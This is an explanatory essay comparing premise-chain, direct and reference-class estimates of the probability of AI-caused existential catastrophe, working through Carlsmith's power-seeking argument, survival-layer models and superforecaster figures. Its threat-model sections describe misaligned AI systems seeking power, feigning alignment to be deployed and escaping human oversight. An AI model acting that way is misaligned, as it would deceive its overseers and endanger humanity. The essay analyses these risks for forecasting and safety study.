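# Combining premise-chain, direct and reference-class estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

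## Three kinds of estimate and why people combine them

Researchers, forecasters and philosophers who write about risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They have three common ways of doing this. For a premise-chain estimate, they break the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. For a direct estimate, they consider the question as a whole and name a figure. For a reference-class estimate, they find similar past events and count how many went badly. The answers can differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody can yet check any of them against the event itself, so anyone who wants a single figure has to choose one estimate or combine several.

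### The event and the number

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Existential Risk* repeats, covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining it simply as extinction would not work. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. Some outcomes would also be about as bad even if people survived. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds a technological civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

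The word "permanently" makes forecasts of such a takeover hard to check. Greaves points out that an observer writing soon afterwards could not be certain that the takeover would last. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

Two people can also use the same word for different events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) initially gave a probability of about 5% to a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large questionnaire, AI researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline and no restriction to power-seeking. The match means little because the survey question is much broader.

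All these numbers are *credences*, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, written as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should add up to 1, so a person with 5% on catastrophe should have 95% on its absence. A credence does not have to be a frequency. There is only one future, so a 5% credence in catastrophe does not mean that one future in twenty goes wrong.

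A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The usual notation is P(B | A), which one reads as "B given A", and the rule for two things both happening is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a field floods on 10% of days, all of them rainy. The chance of both rain and a flood on a given day is the chance of rain, 30%, multiplied by the chance of a flood given rain, one in three, which gives 10%. Multiplying 30% by the overall 10% chance of a flood wrongly gives 3%.

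### One late building, estimated three ways

Suppose a contractor has promised a school a new wing by 1 September, and the head teacher wants to know how likely it is to be late. The figures in this example are invented.

The contractor's planner builds a *premise chain*. She splits an argument into steps, gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get her estimate. She is worried about the steel frame. She puts 50% on the steel arriving late, 60% on the crew having nothing useful to do meanwhile (given a late delivery) and 50% on the crew failing to make up the lost weeks (given both). The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. A planner can at least compare such steps with records. Musselwhite and Gledson (2024), in *An Analysis of Activity-Level Predictability from UK Construction Projects*, collected more than 35,000 lines of programme data from 27 recent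 projects. More than a third of the predictions missed on start date, finish date or duration, and fewer than a third of them got the start date right. But her 15% covers only lateness caused by the steel, and leaves out other causes such as a wet spring.

The site manager gives a *direct estimate* (also called a holistic or gut estimate), which is a probability for the whole conclusion, reached without multiplying steps. He walks round the half-built wing, considers the steel, the weather, the electricians and the client's repeated changes to the windows, and says 35%. That figure can reflect everything he knows, including the planner's worry. But he can't say how much each consideration contributed, so a colleague who thinks the figure is too high has no specific part of the reasoning to dispute.

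In the office, somebody who has never seen the site pulls the files on the firm's last 20 school buildings of about this size and finds that 12 finished late. Her *reference-class estimate*, a probability based on how often something happened in cases judged similar, is 60%. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a three-step procedure in which the forecaster chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a true comparison, establishes how outcomes in that class were distributed, and places the new project in the distribution. Good data exist for some kinds of construction. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts were off by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years of records.

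So the head teacher has 15%, 35% and 60%. None of the three people has made an arithmetical mistake.

### Inside view and outside view

The planner, who reasoned from the details of the case, took the *inside view*, and the colleague with the files took the *outside view*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms after an embarrassing experience of Kahneman's, which *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he had everyone write down how long the remaining work would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula, about comparable teams at the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven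 to ten years. He judged Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book took eight more years to finish.

Fox had made one of the optimistic guesses himself. He knew the history of the other teams but had not thought to use it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke, but argues on general grounds that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. A forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the case, as Fox did when he ranked the team below average.

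Flyvbjerg, who advocates reference-class forecasting, says that it may miss outcomes outside all historical precedent and that the right class is harder to choose when the technology is new. Both limits apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Since then, "outside view" has come to mean much more. For *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, listed the uses he remembered from hundreds of conversations. Besides reference classes, they included extending a trend line, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to expert surveys or conventional wisdom, calling an event improbable "on priors" (before looking at the specific evidence), and distrusting a claim because it resembles science fiction. One model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list for "inside view". His impression was that only about a fifth of uses of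 "outside view" involved a reference class. He was bothered that the good reputation of reference classes carried over to the other uses, and he recommended dropping both terms and naming the specific method instead.

A reviewer of the post found this too absolute, since people misuse many good concepts, and suggested asking speakers what they mean. Another commenter used the terms to mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the moderate version sensible but stood by his own.

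His complaint matters in practice to anyone combining estimates. The evidence that the outside view improves forecasts comes largely from cases like Flyvbjerg's, with many finished projects of one type. It does not support relying on a feeling that the whole topic is weird. A reader who sees "1% on the outside view" cannot tell how much weight to give the figure without knowing which method produced it. In the broad sense, the outside view includes similar cases, track records and other people's opinions, while "reference-class estimate" refers only to the narrow, original sense. A direct estimate may draw on the inside view, the outside view, or both in proportions that the person giving it cannot report.

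### Log-odds

Small probabilities crowd together on a percentage scale, so people usually convert them into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. For example, a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. In log-odds, the step from 1% to 5% (1.65) is about as long as the step from 5% to 20% (1.56), although the first is 4 percentage points and the second is 15. The log-odds of 0.01% are −9.21, so 1% is about as far from 0.01% as it is from 50%, even though 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart.

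The log-odds scale is useful for updating estimates on evidence. If an observation is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not, it doubles the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds whatever the starting estimate. The scale also suits decisions that depend on the ratio between probabilities. For example, an insurer would want roughly a hundred times the premium for a 1% risk that it would want for a 0.01% risk of the same loss. The drawback is that log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and some people do give those answers.

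### No track record and no neutral choice

No track record shows which of the three kinds of estimate is most accurate for AI catastrophe. The nearest thing would be a record on the component questions, and there is little to go on there either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds with feedback between them, of 272 experts. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the extremes: their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. They had precedents to draw on for cybercrime, but there are no historical base rates for misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. The study gives this as one reason why subjective estimates are so hard to calibrate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*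 (2026), a workshop paper, describes a field in which people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and have few methods for assigning probabilities to those scenarios.

Estimates differ widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examines 1,321 researchers' answers to the survey question about extinction or disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, so choosing one over the other changes the result threefold. Kauk also cites a forecasting tournament in which the estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions) differed roughly tenfold.

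Agreement among estimates would not show that they are right either. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is far narrower than the spread of human estimates, but Kauk warns against treating the answers as 241 independent judgments, since they probably reflect published polls and other shared training data.

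Reporting only the answer from the method with the fewest obvious faults gives the other methods a weight of zero, which is a strong claim about methods that nobody has been able to score. Carlsmith remarks in a footnote that possible biases in multiplying many premises do not show that some alternative is preferable. Likewise, the faults of gut estimates or reference classes do not show that another method is better.

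Kokotajlo criticises people who produce an outside-view number and an inside-view number and then add them up with intuitive weights. He denies that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments, recommends this. He is right that a weight chosen without reasons can hide as much as a probability chosen the same way. But that is an argument for giving reasons for the weights, and hardly one for setting all but one of them to zero.

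The remaining option is to treat a premise chain as one model among several. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* draws a similar contrast, for decisions about charity, between following a single chain of reasoning to its conclusion and weighing several perspectives. On this approach, the planner's 15% is evidence about the new wing, and the head teacher still has to ask how far to trust the model behind it. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether an estimate's structure is right, separate from doubt about the numbers in it.

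In the school wing example, if the steel arrives on time, one of the planner's premises is false, and her chain has already allowed for that with the other 50%. If she instead discovers that she was working from an old design and the frame is timber, that is *argument failure*, which means that a chain's structure or credences are too faulty for its product to be useful. The head teacher should not then conclude that the wing will be on time. She needs a *fallback probability*, the probability she would assign after learning that the argument had failed, and she might well take it from the site manager or the files.

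Estimates also differ in *robustness*, which is how little we would expect them to change with more information or a better model. An estimate of 60% based on 2,000 similar buildings is more robust than one of 60% based on 20. Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable when he made it public in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

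## What a premise chain estimates, and in which direction it errs

A premise chain estimates the probability that a catastrophe happens by one particular route. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is a useful example because he gave a credence and reasons for each step, so critics could dispute the steps one at a time.

### Six premises and their product

The route involves what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what the system would gain from power over people. A system counts as misaligned here if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways on inputs it would actually receive.

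Each credence in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises. The last two columns are arithmetic from his credences.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far | Chance that this is the first false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and financially feasible to build | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
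| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's 40% on premise 3 is lower than his general pessimism about alignment might suggest. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, whatever input it received. But the premise covers only the inputs a system will actually receive, and he thinks strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He is also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive enough to deploy. It might pretend to be aligned, but only if it cared about deployment, stood to gain from it and escaped detection.

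On premise 4, he expects smaller failures to give warning and developers to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he also expects there to be many developers, some less cautious than others, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering everyone. But a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in a dire position, so he does not go below 40%.

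### How far the 5% moves

When he entered low-end and high-end credences for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried drawing each credence at random from a range. This narrowed the spread somewhat, but he warns that the method misses certain correlations. If someone's temperament makes them pessimistic about every premise, their credences will all tend to be high, so a product near the top of the range is more likely than it would be with separate draws.

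Moderate disagreements about the premises can produce a large disagreement about their product. A forecaster who reviewed the report gave the premises 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. None of the six is more than twice the corresponding credence in the table, but their product is almost six times as high.

Carlsmith reworked the argument in an appendix to see whether his answer depended on the number or wording of the premises. In the three-premise version, he assigns 65% to feasible APS systems, 35% to the alignment premise and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. He lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives, and he thinks developers without them would be harder to tempt into deploying a misaligned system.

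He also reworded the premises positively, as ways in which things turn out fine. In the short positive version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems are not feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that alignment is not much harder, and if it is, an 80% chance that no such disempowerment follows. The chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is then

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 95%.

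A positive version of all six premises gives about 95% as well. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubts that it does much to remove bias, especially since he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six. His doubt seems right, because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions. Each credence in the six-premise positive version is exactly 100% minus the original, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for the estimate. A better test would be to give the different versions to different people who had seen none of the others.

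### Why the product is a lower bound

Let C be an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and let p be the probability that all six premises are true. If they are all true, C has happened. So

P(C) = p + (1 − p) × P(C | some premise is false).

The identity is exact. The remainder (everything after the plus sign) cannot be negative, so P(C) cannot be lower than p. In that sense the product is a lower bound.

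Carlsmith accepts this and gives examples of catastrophes that the product leaves out. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a misaligned system that did not look attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled. Dividing one or two points by the 95% probability that some premise is false gives about 1% to 2% for P(C | some premise is false).

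The table helps a reader judge whether that is reasonable. In more than a third of the cases where the chain breaks, nobody can feasibly build APS systems by 2070, which makes a catastrophe from power-seeking AI hard to imagine. The 31.2% where premise 3 is the first to fail is more debatable, because someone might think that carelessness is enough for a disaster even if aligned systems are not much harder to build. A 10% chance of catastrophe in those cases alone (an invented figure) would add 3.1 percentage points, more than his whole adjustment. He says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

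The size of the remainder also depends on which event is being estimated. His adjustment leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people or misaligned systems do damage without seeking power. The reviewer who reached 30% for the six premises gave 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. By the same arithmetic, that implies a 7% to 14% chance of such a catastrophe if at least one premise is false.

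However, 5% is a lower bound on the true risk only if the credences are right. If the right credences for premises 3 and 5 were each half of the ones he gave, the product would be 1.3%, and adding two points for other routes would bring the total to only 3.3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of premise chains think that the credences are usually too low, and that multiplying them makes the answer far too low. Their standard example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's credences implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

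Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanations, uses this case to argue that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into stages. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who calls the method doomed and advises people not to use it. The entry accepts that 2% may have been a fair forecast in August, since Trump's nomination surprised many people, but it objects to the 50% chance assigned to each late stage, conditional on success in the earlier ones.

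The comparison with the markets is an imperfect test because traders in March had months of polls and other news, not just the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Critics also picked the case after an unlikely thing had happened. The case still illustrates three different mistakes, and a forecaster can make any of them without the others.

#### Failing to update on earlier premises

A forecaster estimating the probability of a late premise has to imagine a world in which all the earlier premises have come true. Arbital's entry suggests that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. Silver knew that each probability had to be conditional on the earlier stages, but he was probably still picturing Trump as he was in August when he estimated the late ones.

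A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose AI abilities are equally likely to arrive in sudden jumps or gradually. Premise A is that alignment is hard, and premise B is that nobody corrects the failures in time. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if abilities arrive in jumps and a 10% chance if they arrive gradually. Within each scenario, the two premises are independent.

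Before learning anything, a forecaster should give A a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and B the same. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. But if A is true, abilities have probably arrived in jumps, and the chance of that scenario rises from 50% to 90%. So

P(B | A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

and the right answer for both premises is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%. The forecaster who forgot to update was too low by a factor of 1.6. With six such premises, the careless product is 1.6% and the right answer is 26.6%, about 17 times higher.

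Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5 may well share a cause of this kind. As Carlsmith explains, a rapid rise in abilities leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them, and it might also make alignment harder in the first place. He says weak updating may bias his own estimate. His remark that things would look dire by premise 5 shows that he was trying to update, but nobody can tell from the number whether he updated enough.

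The error can also make the product too high. If a trillion-dollar failure frightened governments into banning dangerous systems, the truth of premise 4 would make premise 5 less likely, and a forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the product. Carlsmith takes such responses seriously and cites nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of well-known accidents. So weak updating makes an estimate too low only where the premises tend to be true together.

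#### Reluctance to give high credences

Many people feel that 95% or 99% sounds arrogant, so they choose a probability nearer the middle. This error compounds over several stages. Someone who should put 99% on each of six premises but stops at 90% gets 53% for all six instead of 94%. With twelve premises, they get 28% instead of 89%. The forecaster's answer then depends heavily on how finely they divided the argument, and a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add stages.

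Arbital's entry adds that people who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this. The markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without the market price, many readers would have called those numbers overconfident.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk by 2070 "much too low". Soares and the reviewer who reached 30% both suspected that people avoid very high credences even when they are warranted. The reviewer's explanation was that the premises encourage readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity, whereas safety requires that no developer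 anywhere deploys a system that does. As a hypothetical example, if 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%.

This is a good reason to check whether the credences in premises 4 and 5 are timid, but it does not show that they are. Someone who is only reluctant to write 99% does not usually write 40%. Carlsmith gave specific reasons for doubting premises 3 and 5, and a critic who wants to raise either to 80% has to answer those reasons.

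#### Leaving out routes

Silver's final stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Silver had treated an optional stage as a necessary one, a mistake that always lowers the product of the probabilities.

In the identity, an unnecessary premise moves probability from p to the remainder. The total stays the same as long as the forecaster re-estimates the remainder after adding the premise. Carlsmith avoided the mistake of treating the product as the whole answer by adding a percentage point or two, though people can disagree with him about the size of that adjustment.

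Soares went on to describe the risk disjunctively. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all hold, whereas Soares treats any one of several conditions as enough. A coherent person could get the same probability from either description. In practice, the two draw attention to different things, and the disjunctive form has its own bias.

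TFD's forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many separate routes makes the total far too high. For example, ten mutually exclusive routes with a true probability of 1% each add up to 10%, but someone who gives each one 3% because they are unwilling to go lower will get 30%. TFD rarely sees anyone do the addition. More often, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimate unstated.

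### The steps inside a direct estimate

Yudkowsky advises against breaking the forecast into stages, which leaves the forecaster with a direct estimate. Carlsmith replies that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen, and some events do require many.

Suppose somebody directly estimates a 30% chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. They also accept the 65% and 80% for premises 1 and 2, and think the chance is only 2% if either premise is false. They are then committed to a chance of about 56% if APS systems become feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. They may be happy with that figure or find it much higher than they would have said if asked, but they would not have noticed the commitment without splitting the question.

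Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends step-by-step estimates on similar grounds. Yudkowsky had given two examples of the method failing. One was Silver's forecast, and the other was Kaufman's own estimate of the probability that cryonics would work, that is, that people preserved at very low temperatures could later be revived. Kaufman concedes that the first version of his model needed improvement, but he says that he wanted cryonics to work and was not a sceptic looking for extra stages. He says he set a threshold before he built the model and would have signed up if the estimate had come out above it. He thinks that working through the steps is useful when people have little else to go on, and that it helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

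We cannot infer from two failures how often the method fails. To measure that, we would need a large set of questions with known answers, for which some people had multiplied the probabilities of the stages and others had estimated the conclusion directly. Until then, the three mistakes are good reasons to check a premise chain carefully, but they do not justify multiplying every chain's answer by a standard correction.

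### Multiplying the failures of survival

One can also start by asking how humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. If neither happens, the systems' own goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable systems that do aim to destroy humanity (oversight).

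The three philosophers treat these as four layers of protection, all of which must fail for destruction to occur. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has, and so on through alignment and oversight. They illustrate the calculation with imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the probability each forecaster assigns to a layer succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

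| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability that any given layer fails is nine times the strong optimist's, so across four layers the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Another forecaster, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, is said to get a probability of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because a 75% chance of failure at each of four layers gives about 32%.

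Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist is unreasonable, but they do not settle on one of these rows. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk below 5% would require alignment and oversight to succeed at least 75% of the time when the plateaus fail. They think this is a lot to ask. A ban would need the whole world to agree, although each country would gain from continuing. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for the few thousand years they have in mind. As an illustration, a risk of 0.1% a year would add up to 63% over a thousand years.

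Starting from survival pushes optimists to say what they expect to go right, but the estimate is still subject to the multiple-stage problem. The moderate optimist's 6.25% comes from giving each of four layers a 50% chance of failing, and a fifth layer at 50% would halve it. Weak updating can also make the product too low, because the chance that a later layer fails isn't raised enough to account for earlier failures. For example, if alignment has failed because AI systems are in strategic conflict with people, the systems will also be harder to oversee, as the paper notes.

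### The routes nobody listed

In a published commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four layers may not cover every way of surviving. He describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. There is no plateau, because nobody has stopped progress, and no oversight in the normal sense, because some of the systems are beyond human control. Humanity survives only because any system that tried to take over would meet resistance from the others. He compares this to human society, where no single person can cause an existential catastrophe and large groups who might want to would struggle to coordinate.

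Adding a final category for "any other way of surviving" would make the list complete by definition. Dung replies that this does not help with the estimate, because a scenario affects a forecaster's credence only if the forecaster has thought of it, and nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a category whose contents are unknown. Broadening the definition of "oversight" to include the world of competing systems does not help either if the forecaster forgets that world when assigning a probability to oversight.

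A second exact identity shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that all the listed routes to survival fail. A catastrophe can happen only if they all fail, so

P(catastrophe) = q × P(catastrophe | all the listed routes fail).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so q is an upper bound, again provided the credences are right. If unlisted routes would save humanity in 20% of the cases where the listed ones fail, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to 5%. The true figure would be a tenth of q only if unlisted routes would save humanity in 90% of those cases.

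In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their product is in principle an upper bound, and they are happy to add competing AI systems as a fifth way of surviving, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. Suppose you estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party from the chances of illness, a better party and a babysitter cancelling. Your friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be unusual, so your estimate is fairly reliable in practice.

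The comparison works because people have often had friends miss parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so we have much less reason to trust that the list contains the main routes. The arithmetic still supports part of the reply, because one or two forgotten routes with modest chances of success would lower the estimate by only a fraction. Lowering it by a factor of ten would take one very promising route or a great many less promising ones.

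### When the two products bracket the answer

Dung proposes using both a chain of steps towards catastrophe and a list of survival routes. The chain tends to give too low a probability of catastrophe because it misses some ways of being destroyed, and the list tends to give too high a probability because it misses some ways of being saved. The true probability should therefore lie between the two products. This follows from the two identities for someone with the right credences about one clearly defined event.

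Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are estimates for different events, so the risk need not lie between them. Carlsmith's figure covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, whereas *AI Survival Stories* covers destruction by AI over a few thousand years. *AI Survival Stories* counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world in which AI systems rule politically and leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Some of Carlsmith's catastrophes might be of this kind. The others would count under both definitions, so most of his 5% would carry over as a lower bound for the longer period. But we can infer very little about how low the risk is before 2070 from a figure for several thousand years.

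The two products can also contradict each other. If one person accepts 5% from a premise chain and 0.01% from a list of survival routes for the same event, at least one estimate must be wrong. Dung recommends this comparison as an independent test. It works only when both estimates come from the same person, because different people may simply disagree.

He also expects the gap between the bounds to narrow as people consider more scenarios. Each new way of being destroyed raises the lower bound, as long as its probability is conditional on the earlier ones not happening, so that nothing is counted twice. Each new way of surviving reduces the upper bound. But the forecaster has to assign a credence to every added scenario, and the bias that TFD described can push the lower bound above the true probability if the forecaster overestimates the probabilities of many unlikely routes to destruction.

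Both products can be too low at once, and the test will not detect this. In the earlier invented example, suppose that if progress is sudden, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true and each of four survival routes has a 90% chance of failing. If progress is gradual, all these chances are 10%. A forecaster who never updates gets 1.6% from the premises and 6.25% from the survival routes, and concludes that the risk lies in between. With proper updating, the figures are 26.6% and 32.8%.

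## What direct estimates add to a premise chain

In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises and for the argument as a whole. Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting company, ran the project under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that then employed Carlsmith. The project therefore provides a premise-chain estimate and a direct estimate from the same group on the same question.

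Carlsmith published the forecasters' final median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. The right-hand column is calculated from the other figures.

| Premise (by 2070) | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 80% | 80% |
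| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.52% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.21% |

The forecasters' medians for the six individual premises multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for all six together was 1%, about five times as high. They also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities. They put 40% on AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, 6% on an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those two figures multiply to 2.4%.

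### Why one group gave 0.2%, 1% and 2.4%

Differences in the event and the deadline could explain the whole gap between 1% and 2.4%. The AGI question runs 130 years longer. It also counts catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false, such as one where aligned systems were no harder to build than misaligned ones. But the 2.4% leaves out any AGI that first arrives after 2070. The questions also cover different kinds of system, and the forecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI to exist by 2070. Carlsmith accepts that the definitions allow for a difference in likelihood but questions whether they justify one so large.

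These explanations do not account for the gap between 0.2% and 1%, because both figures concern the same premises and deadline. Part of that gap may be purely statistical. The product of a group's medians generally differs from the median of its members' products, as an invented example with two premises shows.

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 4% |
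| B | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

All three forecasters multiply correctly, and their median answer is 4%, but the medians in the bottom row multiply to only 1%. A doubts the first premise and B doubts the second, and multiplying the medians combines both doubts as if one person held them. Multiplying the medians can also give an answer that is too high. If C gave 50% to each premise, the medians would multiply to 25%, while the median product would still be 4%. The two calculations agree if ranking the forecasters from most to least sceptical gives the same order on every premise.

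A group of superforecasters could easily disagree about where Carlsmith's argument is weakest, so this effect might account for much of the fivefold gap, though we can't tell how much from the medians alone.

The rest may be inconsistency, meaning that individual forecasters gave the conclusion a higher probability than their own premises implied. Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy to its forecasters and asked whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

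Good Judgment's public spreadsheet of individual forecasts comes from an earlier round than the medians, so comparing the product of each person's premise probabilities with their overall figure in it tests only their early answers. The forecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters added forecasts there, and everyone could revise until the final update in May 2023. Very small numbers are also easy to record wrongly. The original data listed one reviewer at 0.01% on several questions, but when Carlsmith read the review, he thought one of these entries should be "less than 0.5%".

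One practical use of a direct estimate is to work out how far the premises would have to move to match it. Suppose a single forecaster held all six medians and also the 1%, and so had to change something. If they kept the 1% and the other five premises, they would have to raise their credence in premise 5 from 5% to about 24%. They should then ask whether AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would have a one in four chance of permanently disempowering humanity. If that seems absurd to them, they should lower the 1%.

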